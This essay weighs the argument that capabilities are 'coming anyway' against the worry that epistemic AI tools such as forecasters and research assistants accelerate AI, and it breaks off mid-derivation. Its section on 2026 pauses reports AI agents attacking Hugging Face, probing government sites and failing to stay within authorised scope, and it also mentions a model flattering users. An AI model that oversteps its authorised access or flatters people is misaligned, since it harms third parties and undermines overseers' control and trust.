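# "The capabilities are coming anyway": does this answer the worry that epistemic AI tools speed up AI?

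## The acceleration worry and the reply to it

Epistemic AI means AI systems and tools, such as forecasters, research assistants and fact-checkers, that are meant to help people find out what is true and decide well. The field is also called "AI for epistemics". Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* uses that name for both getting AI systems to give more truthful answers and building tools that improve their users' thinking. Some people build such tools because they expect AI to become dangerous and think that better-informed governments, companies and researchers would handle the danger better.

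These builders often hear that their work may bring the danger closer, since an AI that reasons better about policy may also reason better about how to build more powerful AI. A common answer, the coming-anyway reply, is that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models) will build the same capabilities regardless, so building them for safety reasons adds negligible acceleration.

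### Three examples of epistemic AI

A forecasting system takes a question, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty before December, searches the news and returns a probability. Its builders want to test it on past questions without exposing it to the answers, which is hard because web pages change after the event. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) describes how Halawi and colleagues dealt with this by letting their system search only a small number of websites whose articles are easy to date.

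The non-profit laboratory Ought built Elicit, a literature-search assistant, and later spun it off as a separate company. By August 2022, about 10,000 people a month were using it. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question session that month, the team explained how the software could help a researcher find out whether a study was double-blind. It could break that question into smaller ones, such as whether the participants were blinded and whether there was a placebo, until a language model only has to judge whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo. Much of Elicit is therefore scaffolding, software around a model that raises its performance without retraining it.

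Unlike a tool that answers people's questions, a benchmark of judgement is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare their models. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) proposes benchmarks for metacognition, roughly a system's ability to monitor and correct its own thinking. To score well, a model might have to detect when it has too little information to answer.

### Why people build these tools for safety

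The usual rationale is differential development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that general AI progress will drive many applications, but argues that people still have some control over when a particular one appears. They may be able to shift the timing by a few weeks or months for obviously profitable applications, and by many months or even years for those the market neglects. A small shift can matter if it changes the order of events, for instance if AI can automate safety research before it can automate the research that makes AI more powerful.

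Epistemic tools are meant to help by improving human decisions. The 2024 piece from Forethought attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors", because hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over but many underestimate the chance that it will. Its author's estimate of the probability of takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This is one person's subjective estimate and nobody can check it, but it explains why someone with this view would spend years on a forecasting tool.

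The same piece separates "understanding", which covers forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, from "building", which covers coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. The author hopes that AI can get better at understanding without getting equally better at building, because building usually offers quicker feedback and neater mathematical models, while understanding requires combining messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political bias. The author notes exceptions to all of this. If AI cannot improve at understanding without improving equally at building, there is no point in differential development here.

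### The worry at its strongest

The worry is that work on epistemic AI tools will bring forward the threshold date, which is the date on which AI reaches a stated level of capability, such as being able to do nearly all the work of an AI researcher. The counterfactual speed-up from a contribution is how much earlier something happens than it would have if nobody had made that contribution. The general speed-up is the counterfactual speed-up of AI capabilities as a whole, rather than of one tool. A contribution could make a forecasting tool arrive a year earlier but bring the threshold date forward by only an hour.

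The worry is strongest when the skill is general. A reader in Ought's question session was not much troubled by a chess program, but felt less safe with something "intentionally meant for 'high quality reasoning'", since good reasoning is useful for nearly everything, including things its builders would hate. Ought answered that it could monitor and restrict use. This addresses misuse by customers, but doesn't prevent other developers from copying a published method into their own models.

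Copying of this kind is one route to capability spillover, a gain in general AI capability from work with another purpose, such as safety. Work on metacognition could plausibly have the same effect. In an online discussion of *Imagining and building wise machines*, one commenter welcomed the focus on metacognitive checks but also expected them to become a major source of capability gains. AI systems also need far more examples to learn from than people do, and fields like philosophy or long-range strategy offer few. A commenter on *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* asked whether good machine judgement in such fields would require AI to learn as efficiently as humans do, an advance that "seems scary from a capabilities/timelines perspective". Both comments are individual readers' guesses, unsupported by measurement, but they show why calling a project "epistemic"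 doesn't guarantee that its gains will stay within it.

Some safety researchers have asked their field to avoid spillover by measuring a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety, and by preferring work that improves safety more than general progress would have anyway. This rule is hard to apply to truthfulness, which combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (reporting them with the right confidence) and honesty (reporting what one believes). Calibration and honesty look like safety goals, but accuracy is a capability, and a system that maximally pursued truth would be a general research machine. A literature-search assistant or a forecaster needs a lot of accuracy. The same researchers don't count every indirect effect, because even talking about AI risk draws attention and perhaps money to AI, and a rule against that would also prohibit safety work.

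Epistemic tools can also speed up AI without anyone copying their methods. AI researchers can use a research assistant to do their own work faster, and a successful product may attract investors to AI in general.

The basic reason an earlier threshold date would be bad is that fast development risks producing extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how to use them well, as Tomasik argues in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. Safety researchers need time to find problems, try remedies and discover that some fail, and many of these steps have to happen in sequence. Legislatures, regulators and treaty negotiators are slower still, and an earlier date would leave all these groups less time.

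*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post from people at the AI safety company Conjecture, concludes from this that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI (general AI with goals its makers did not intend) above 10% should see faster public progress towards AGI as obviously bad, and should accept it only on overwhelming evidence of a benefit. The post also claims that early gains compound, so that a slight push now brings catastrophe significantly nearer. But a commenter pointed out that if capabilities grow exponentially, a contribution brings forward the date they reach a given threshold only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. Compounding adds nothing further. The worry is stronger without the compounding claim, because it then depends only on the point that lost time can't be recovered.

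People disagree about how bad it is to lose the time. Another commenter under the post argued that faster progress now tends to slow progress later, because much of what was easy to find has already been found. Suppose AI is one year more advanced today, but the threshold date moves by only half a year. The world loses a year now and gains half a year near the threshold, when safety researchers can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones. If time near the threshold is worth twice as much as time now, the two cancel out. The commenter still thought faster progress in 2023 was probably harmful, but less than it first appears. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* lists considerations for and against a later date, such as more time for AI tools to improve government decisions, but also more Chinese influence over the outcome, which the paper counts against waiting. Someone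 who fears nuclear war or engineered pandemics more than AI may even prefer the earlier date. The coming-anyway reply is attractive because it seems to make this disagreement irrelevant, since nobody has to agree on how bad an earlier date would be if the date does not move.

### The reply in numbered premises

Written out in full, the reply runs:

1. Frontier developers will build the capability.
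2. They will do so soon.
3. The safety-motivated contribution changes neither the date on which the capability arrives, nor who gets it, nor the form it takes.
4. So the general speed-up is negligible.

Premise 1 alone does little to answer the worry, because a capability that developers would certainly have built ten years from now can still arrive nine years early. Premise 2 limits how early it can arrive. Suppose a safety group publishes a forecasting method in March, and a frontier developer would have released an equivalent in September. The method then arrives six months early, and any harm from its early arrival has to come from what people do with it in those months. AI progress in general probably speeds up by much less than six months, since most of it does not depend on a forecasting method, but the speed-up could still be more than zero.

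So the argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is easy to overlook because premises 1 and 2 seem to include it but don't. The frontier developer might have kept the method inside a closed product, whereas the safety group published it online, where developers behind the frontier can use it. Or the group might have released a dataset that anyone can train on, when the developer would have released only a finished model. In either case the capability was coming anyway, but the group's contribution still changed something that matters for how fast AI advances.

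The conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes think. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* pointed out that claiming the harm is small doesn't give a reason to do the work. Someone whose only aim was to make AI more powerful could not defend the project on safety grounds by saying it makes little difference.

### Inevitable, tiny, or replaceable

The reply is appealing partly because it shifts between three claims. Each needs different evidence and can be true while the others are false.

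"It is inevitable" means that AI will have this capability at some date, whatever anyone does now. This supports premise 1 but doesn't establish when the capability will arrive, so it could still come early.

The reply "my share is tiny" is about the size of a project's contribution compared with everything else that pushes AI forward. It can be true of a two-person team with a modest grant even if no one else would have done their project. Ought gave partly this reply when a reader asked whether Elicit might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. It said that it would be surprising if Elicit helped capabilities much compared with tools and organisations that pursue them on purpose. Ought conceded a "non-zero contribution", but added that a tool useful enough to speed up capabilities research noticeably should be just as useful to safety research. That is true only if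 safety researchers take up the tool as readily as everyone else, and Ought admitted that it was not yet serving them very well.

The argument that "someone would take my place" is that if this team had not done the work, another would have done nearly the same thing at nearly the same time. The team's contribution can then be enormous and the counterfactual speed-up still close to nothing. Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF, the training of models on human ratings of their answers, uses both this replacement argument and the argument that the contribution is a small share of the total. The Conjecture post objects to the replacement argument in particular, because few researchers work at the cutting edge and an idea that looks obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest for some time. Whether that is true is a question about the history of inventions, which calculations about budgets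 or head-counts cannot settle. Such calculations can settle whether a share is small, but small shares add up when many people rely on the same excuse.

### Forethought's more careful answer

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) address the worry in the first appendix of *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, and their answer does not rest on inevitability. They first grant that people differ on how seriously to take the worry, so no single answer is likely to satisfy every reader. Then they sort applications by how close they are to the core of AI progress.

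Some applications seem peripheral, and their example is automated negotiation. A better negotiation tool does not help anyone train a better model, so it can affect the threshold date only indirectly. They suggest that it may add to the general hype and bring more investment into AI, which would shorten the time to powerful AI, and that it may also draw talented people away from other areas of AI, which would lengthen it. They expect the net effect to be very small, and they expect the benefits of a well-chosen application to matter far more.

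The reply includes no figures for either effect, and the talent effect depends on where the people come from. When an engineer leaves a team that trains frontier models to build negotiation software, that team slows down a little. But projects with a safety mission may well recruit from safety research, and that does not slow frontier training.

Other applications could have a real effect on the threshold date. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give the example of automating research in one area, which may help to automate research in another. For such applications, they propose comparing the expected benefit of having the application earlier with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and powerful AI came correspondingly later. If an AI research assistant reached governments a year sooner but brought the threshold date forward by a day, the comparison would be between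 a year of better-informed decisions and whatever safety researchers and legislators would have done with the extra day. Any harm from the general speed-up counts against the application. They add that the benefits will probably outweigh the harm in some cases, however bad one thinks an earlier date is, and that the balance may shift over time as AI applications come to matter more in the world.

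This is much more careful than the bare reply. The argument about peripheral tools rests on what the tool does, so it would hold even if no frontier developer ever planned to build one. Where a tool is not peripheral, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt count the harm from acceleration instead of assuming there is none. The hard part is deciding whether a given epistemic tool is peripheral. A negotiation tool is a fairly easy case, and forecasting of elections and treaties looks about as peripheral. A research assistant that reads machine-learning papers is much closer to their case of automated research, and a benchmark for metacognition could fall into either category, depending on what developers do to raise their scores. The 2024 piece from Forethought gives a practical example of drawing this distinction. Its author would like forecasting models that have never seen recent events, which for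 the longest time spans would require training on mostly machine-written text. The author recommends against working on how to train models that way, because it would be very useful for AI capabilities, and expects capabilities researchers to explore it on their own.

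## Which epistemic capabilities frontier developers build on their own

Premise 1 of the coming-anyway reply is that frontier developers will build the capability. This is easy to check for skills they already sell, but much harder for long-range judgement or philosophy, which few customers ask for and nobody knows how to score. The success of reasoning models may be a poor guide to whether developers will build these capabilities, even though it makes the premise look obvious.

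### Reasoning and search

Within about four months, three developers released models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model of this kind, in September 2024. Google released an experimental "thinking" model that December, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

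Frontier developers had strong reasons to build models that reason at length. Such models are better at mathematics and programming, and companies pay a lot for programming help. Programming also suits reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, because a computer can run the code and check the result. Forethought says this access to ground truth is part of why AI coding tools are so good. By 2026 language models could solve important open problems in mathematics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who had doubted a year earlier that such models could compete with the best human forecasters says this progress helped change their mind.

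Better general reasoning does seem to improve forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasters. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) compared two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned for longer scored higher in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3 with longer reasoning, on a scale where zero is average accuracy. All the pairs answered the same questions, so the eight results are not independent. A safety group that set out to improve general reasoning would be duplicating the developers' main commercial project, so premise 1 is about as secure here as it can be. But reasoning is also close to the core of AI progress, so even a few weeks' head start could matter.

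"Deep research" products search the web many times, read what they find and write a report with citations. Google launched one in December 2024. OpenAI followed in February 2025, at first only for subscribers paying $200 a month, and Perplexity, xAI and Anthropic had their own by April. Developers have a clear incentive to build these products because people whose jobs involve days of reading will pay for them.

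Ought's Elicit had thousands of users by August 2022, more than two years before Google's product. OpenAI described WebGPT, an experimental model that searched the web and cited its sources, in December 2021, but took about three years to sell a mature version. Someone who used the coming-anyway reply to defend Elicit in 2022 would have been right that developers would build the capability, but wrong to expect it within months. Elicit's effective lead was shorter than two years, though, because it did a narrower job than the later products and had much weaker models to work with.

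Web search is now close to a commodity. Metaculus ran eleven forecasting bots that used the same model with different search set-ups, and found no search provider clearly better than the others. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do a week's worth of human research and analysis in half an hour, although it still can't read some web pages that people can.

### Forecasting in late 2026

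The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, mostly markets where people bet on events, and software generates the other half from data such as share prices. The basic measure of error is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A lower score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

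Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that in January 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI entries by 0.017 points, or about a year of AI progress at the recent rate. They extrapolated that AI would catch up in November. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi is a specialist firm, but xAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, and the fact that they entered suggests that they care about forecasting without any push from safety groups.

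The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds because the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute warns that extrapolating from those predictions gets less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to measuring improving AI systems against this fixed baseline, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

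Another problem is that forecasters answering the market questions see a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries against market prices and found 442 clearly less accurate. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 on a 100-point index when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, barely above the 50 that anyone gets by always answering 50%. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would do where no market exists, though the contest isn't unfair on this account, since the superforecasters saw the prices too.

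The Metaculus tournaments use current human forecasts, which the bots cannot see. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. On yes-or-no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. The bots averaged −1.25, equivalent on such questions to giving the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, they averaged −20, or about 18% less. The spring 2026 gap is too small to distinguish from chance on 99 questions, although nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

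On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, an individual in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours and with a couple of thousand dollars of computing and data, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and a single cup involves a lot of luck. But forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning that cup at only 15%, as Scott Alexander noted that summer in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

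Money explains much of this interest. Veniamin Veselovsky of the forecasting startup Preseen says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are the quickest buyers. His co-founder turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week over a question that the startup FutureSearch answers in ten minutes for a few dollars. Forethought expects that people are probably already willing to invest in forecasting, and premise 1 should hold when they are.

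### Plain models or specialist systems

The top forecasters are mostly specialist systems, but they run on frontier models. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. In the version described in January, the forecasts came from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Mantic, a British startup, adds data from behind paywalls. These firms contribute scaffolding, data and sometimes extra training, but they depend on frontier developers for most of the underlying skill.

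How much this adds is uncertain. In October 2025 xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question and its standard search and programming tools, then averaged eight forecasts. This nearly plain model tied with Cassi's elaborate pipeline. The Metaculus tournaments suggest a growing advantage for specialists. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give different models the same standard prompt. The best of them came first in early 2025, second in the following quarter, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. But Metaculus kept the same models in its bots all season, while its rivals could upgrade. Its best bot used GPT-5.1, and most of the leading competitors who answered a survey had moved to GPT-5.4, so better models explain some of the gap.

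An earlier Metaculus estimate was that scaffolding was worth nine months of model progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander puts plain ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialists. Some of this lead may come from market prices. Cassi has a model reconsider any forecast that differs a lot from the market's, which improved its score by almost 0.01 Brier points. The best AI score improved by 0.015 points in the year to October 2025, so this step was worth roughly eight months of progress, but it doesn't help with questions that no market covers.

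For forecasting, Premise 1 therefore needs a small amendment to say that frontier developers, or businesses and hobbyists using their models, will build good short-range forecasters. A safety group that makes one is probably less than a year ahead of the plain models, and its work should shift the threshold date by far less than that. But people who profit from trading on forecasts have a reason to keep their best methods private, so a hedge fund may build a secret forecaster anyway without a public one becoming available.

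### Skills that are hard to check

Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's 2024 piece on AI for epistemics, can imagine a future in which frontier developers keep working to make their models strong forecasters and strategic analysts, and share the results with other important institutions. He can also imagine one in which they use their models almost exclusively for other tasks, such as technical research. He admits that being able to imagine both may only reflect his own ignorance, but takes it as a hint that people's actions now could determine which one happens.

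Finnveden's contrast between "understanding" and "building" suggests why developers might choose the second future. It is easier to measure whether a company has developed a powerful technology than whether it correctly predicted that releasing the technology would cause a catastrophe. If developers favor work whose success they can measure, they will put more effort into building than into understanding. The forecasting results of 2026, which came after Finnveden wrote, count against the bleakest version of this worry, since short-range forecasting is part of understanding and has improved quickly. But short-range forecasting also has the best feedback of any part of understanding, because every question gets an answer within months.

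Long-range forecasting has no such feedback. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead. One of Mantic's own forecasters thinks human judgement is still better over periods of years, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. When Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, one answered 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody will know before 2040. A hedge fund that earns its money on this year's prices has little reason to pay to find out whether AI can forecast that far ahead.

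Governments would most need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular decision. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer them. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. A bad economy may help the opposition win an election and then persist, so a forecast could link the opposition's victory to a weak economy even if its policies do no harm. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. Commercial demand has therefore produced conditional forecasting tools before anyone has shown that they work. If "the capability" means reliable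 advice about decisions, premise 1 is still unproven.

Strategic and policy analysis has some paying customers. Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation in its sector may develop, and it has worked for the British government. Such customers create an incentive to predict what regulators will do. The incentive to work out what regulators ought to do is weaker, because the benefits of a better treaty or law are spread over millions of people who don't buy the analysis. General reasoning will surely help with both, so it would be surprising if models stayed bad at policy while getting much better at everything else. But they could easily lag for years in judging politically charged evidence, where their developers have little to gain from improving them.

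Philosophy is harder still. Forethought asks how anyone could tell whether a new framing of a problem clarifies it or merely feels satisfying. If developers train a model on answers that people find helpful, it may become more persuasive about philosophy but no better at it. Human experts can supply some of the missing judgement, but this gets relatively more expensive as AI automates the rest of the research. Developers may still want a model that is good at philosophy for their own decisions, for instance about whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, but there is little sign of a market that would make them build one.

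Candour, meaning telling users what they may not want to hear, can even drive customers away. Alexander points out that users react badly to any hint of political bias, so companies train their models to avoid opinions on controversial questions. He thinks this is mostly wise, but it leaves the models silent where careful thinking might help most, and at worst they repeat the user's opinion back. Training on user ratings can make this worse. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered people, and traced part of the problem to training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. The withdrawal shows that embarrassment sets some limit on flattery, but not that anyone will pay for candour. Users may not welcome an honest assessment of their business plan from a machine any more than from a colleague.

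Developers may not build these skills on their own, which weakens the "coming anyway" reply but doesn't prove that work on them is dangerous. Developers neglect candour partly because it adds little to what they sell, and it may add little to general capabilities for the same reason. Someone who works on candour can't claim that somebody else would have done the same, and needs to argue instead that the work is peripheral to AI progress.

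### What the pauses of 2026 show

Even where the incentive is strong, developers sometimes pause. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. According to its September account, *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

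In September, the Associated Press reported another halt in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters relayed a report, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on the speed of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

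These decisions apparently changed dates only slightly. By Thanksgiving OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI #196*. Amodei has since published a second essay on what AI legislation should include, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who check a developer's work from within, according to *AI #197*. So far the pauses look like delays of weeks or a few months in response to particular failures of control. They are evidence that developers can hold back, but weaker evidence that they would do so for years.

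Katja Grace's 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* argues for taking longer restraint seriously and objects to the assumption that people will inevitably build any technology that is valuable enough. Her counterexamples include human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering and much of nuclear power. Many countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, without needing a treaty to stop them, although it might make them more competitive. Laws, ethical norms and ordinary caution can keep a profitable technology off the market.

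The usual reply is that competition makes AI different. A developer that stops loses customers to one that continues, and a government that restrains its own companies may fear falling behind a rival state. Some makers of forecasting tools share this fear, and Veselovsky worries that Russia or China may have better systems. Grace answers that a race only makes sense if winning is worth something. If the winner is likely to lose control of its AI, a developer that understands this has a selfish reason to slow down. Her answer depends on developers agreeing about the danger, and many don't, so it shows only that restraint is possible.

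Her examples also fit some parts of epistemic AI better than others. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which a few companies control and regulators can find. Liang built his forecaster in his spare time, and no plausible agreement between companies would have stopped him. Restraint could therefore delay better models while leaving many people free to add scaffolding to existing ones.

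The coming-anyway reply is also weaker if frontier developers pause, because they would no longer soon build what outside groups publish. Suppose again that a safety group publishes a forecasting method six months before a frontier developer would have released it. If the developer pauses for a year, the method comes out eighteen months early instead of six. If it turns out to be useful for training or automated research, other developers can use it throughout a pause that was meant to slow AI progress. Someone who hopes for a long pause therefore can't also assume that everything they publish was about to appear anyway. For a peripheral tool such as an election forecaster, the longer head start may still have almost no effect on AI progress.

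How far premise 1 can be trusted varies by capability:

| Capability | Incentive for developers | Who led | How secure premise 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Very strong: sales of programming help, answers a computer can check | OpenAI, soon followed by Google and DeepSeek | Very secure unless developers pause for a long time |
| Search with synthesis | Strong: saves paying users hours of reading | Elicit in literature search; Google and OpenAI in general deep research | Secure, though mature products took years |
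| Short-range forecasting | Strong: trading profits and business risk | Specialist firms and hobbyists using frontier models, with xAI and Google DeepMind close behind | Secure if it includes firms that build on frontier models |
| Long-range and conditional forecasting | Mixed: customers exist, but accuracy is hard to show | Startups sell conditional forecasts; no proven leader | Doubtful for reliable versions |
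| Strategic and policy analysis | Moderate for predicting policy, weak for improving it | No clear leader | Partly secure, through better general reasoning |
| Philosophy | Weak: few buyers and no agreed test | No clear leader | Insecure |
| Candour | Weak, sometimes negative | No clear leader | Insecure, beyond avoiding obvious flattery |

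## Would someone else have found it? Evidence from multiple discovery

Premise 2 of the coming-anyway reply is that frontier developers will build the capability soon. This premise can be false even when they have every reason to build it, as Elicit's long lead over commercial deep research suggests. Historians of science have long asked how soon a second team would have made the same discovery. For a century, some sociologists have argued that science normally advances through multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently find the same idea or method.

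What matters for the reply is the gap between the first discovery and the second, because that is how early the method arrives.

### Lists of simultaneous inventions

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made at about the same time. Five men claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have run the first electric railway. Kelly (2010) quotes their question about the railway: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any single inventor.

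Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He collected 264 multiple discoveries and argued that "singletons", discoveries that only one person ever makes, are the odd cases that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished, so other people had to rediscover them.

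In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current that physicists now call Ohm's law. Georg Ohm published it in 1827, 46 years later. Merton could count this as a multiple discovery, and it is a good example of inevitability, but premise 2 would have been false because the second discovery took so long.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. People who say an AI capability is coming anyway usually have the first condition in mind. The second is easier to overlook, and it can go unmet for years after the tools are available.

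Critics of these lists have mostly questioned whether the discoveries on them were really the same. The historian Yehuda Elkana argued that the supposed co-discoverers of the conservation of energy had given different answers to different problems, and that their answers only look alike in hindsight. Merton never published his list, and Ogburn and Thomas relied on whatever happened to be in the histories of science.

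A bigger problem is that the lists have no denominator. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens. Multiples are also easier to notice, because rivals quarrel over the credit, sometimes in court, and historians write about the quarrel. An invention that only one person was close to making leaves no such record. There is also a bias in the other direction. Once a discovery is published, other people read about it and work on something else, so some singletons must be discoveries that a second team would have made a month later.

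Even a second discoverer may not do much with the discovery. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. This is the standard example of an invention that would have been made without its inventor. But Gray was a telegraph expert, and he chose to concentrate on sending several telegraph messages down one wire because he thought it would make much more money. Bikard (2013) summarises this explanation, by the historian David Hounshell, in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*. Without Bell, someone would still have had the idea of a telephone that day, but it might have taken longer for telephones to become available.

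### How far behind the rivals are

Newer studies look for rival teams systematically. Bikard relied on scientists' habit of sharing credit between co-discoverers by citing them together. He searched the references of 42,106 articles from 15 leading journals for pairs of papers that had no author in common and were published no more than one calendar year apart. He kept a pair only if more than half of the articles that cited either paper cited both, and if every article that cited both put the two citations side by side. This left 720 pairs, published 1.8 months apart on average, including 373 that came out in the same month.

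In one case, three American teams found that one type of immune cell needs help from another type to remember an infection. They submitted their papers on 3 December 2002, 13 January 2003 and 11 February 2003, all before the first paper appeared in print on 20 February. Without the first team, the others would have reported the same discovery within weeks.

The 1.8-month figure can't be taken as the usual wait for a second discovery, because the method excludes any rival who was more than a calendar year behind. Publication dates can also make rivals look closer than they were, since journals sometimes hold one paper to print it beside another, and 267 of the pairs shared an issue. Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, released a much larger set, which INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* puts at 10,927 pairs, but the medical database he searched holds 29.3 million papers.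 The method doesn't work on most of those papers because they are too obscure, so the true share of multiples is higher than this comparison suggests, though Clancy still expects it to be well below 3%.

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules, allows a more complete count of multiple discoveries. Its journals require researchers to deposit each structure in a shared database, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposit dates to find teams that had finished the same or a very similar structure before either could have seen the other's. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

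In one race, two teams worked out the structure of an enzyme complex that helps to clear toxins. A team at the University of California, Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University deposited an almost identical one a week later. Irvine's became public in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine could have said, with nearly complete justification, that the result was coming anyway. About 95% of projects had no rival that close. Many may have had one a year or two behind, but the study's main sample leaves those out.

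Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be beaten to publication after submitting a paper. The average answer was 27%, but the actual rate in the database was about 3%. Scientists in this competitive field therefore overestimated the risk about ninefold. AI researchers may be better judges of their own field, but a researcher's feeling that someone else is about to publish the same thing is weak evidence for premise 2.

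Several studies suggest that a rival beats a team to publication on about 2–3% of projects. Clancy uses these rates to estimate roughly how long the world would wait for an idea if the team dropped it. If a project takes a year, and the chance that somebody else publishes the idea stays at 2–3% in every later year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years.

This applies to an average paper, and important ones attract more rivals. In Hill and Stein's data, papers from races had about 26 citations after five years, against 17 for the rest. Stein (2021) reports that structures with more apparent potential draw more competition and get finished faster. Clancy supposes that an important idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, which would cut the chance of it going 20 years without rediscovery to 12%. He concludes that the central ideas in science have many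 potential discoverers, while minor ones have few. The ideas most likely to be long delayed if their discoverer had missed them are those whose importance only becomes clear afterwards, because hardly anyone was looking for them.

The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians apart for long enough to test this. Clancy retells the story of Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might be able to help. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, he found that they had already done a lot of work on such problems. The United States had many capable mathematicians, but too few of them were working in that area.

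### A race between teams

A simple model shows how the gap depends on the number of rivals. Suppose n teams are independently looking for the same method, and each finds it at a constant rate of r a year. If r is 0.5, a team working alone needs two years on average. Economists have used models like this for patent races since around 1980.

Together the teams succeed at a rate of nr a year, so the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(nr) years. Without one of the teams, the average wait is 1/((n − 1)r). The expected delay from removing a team at the start is the difference:

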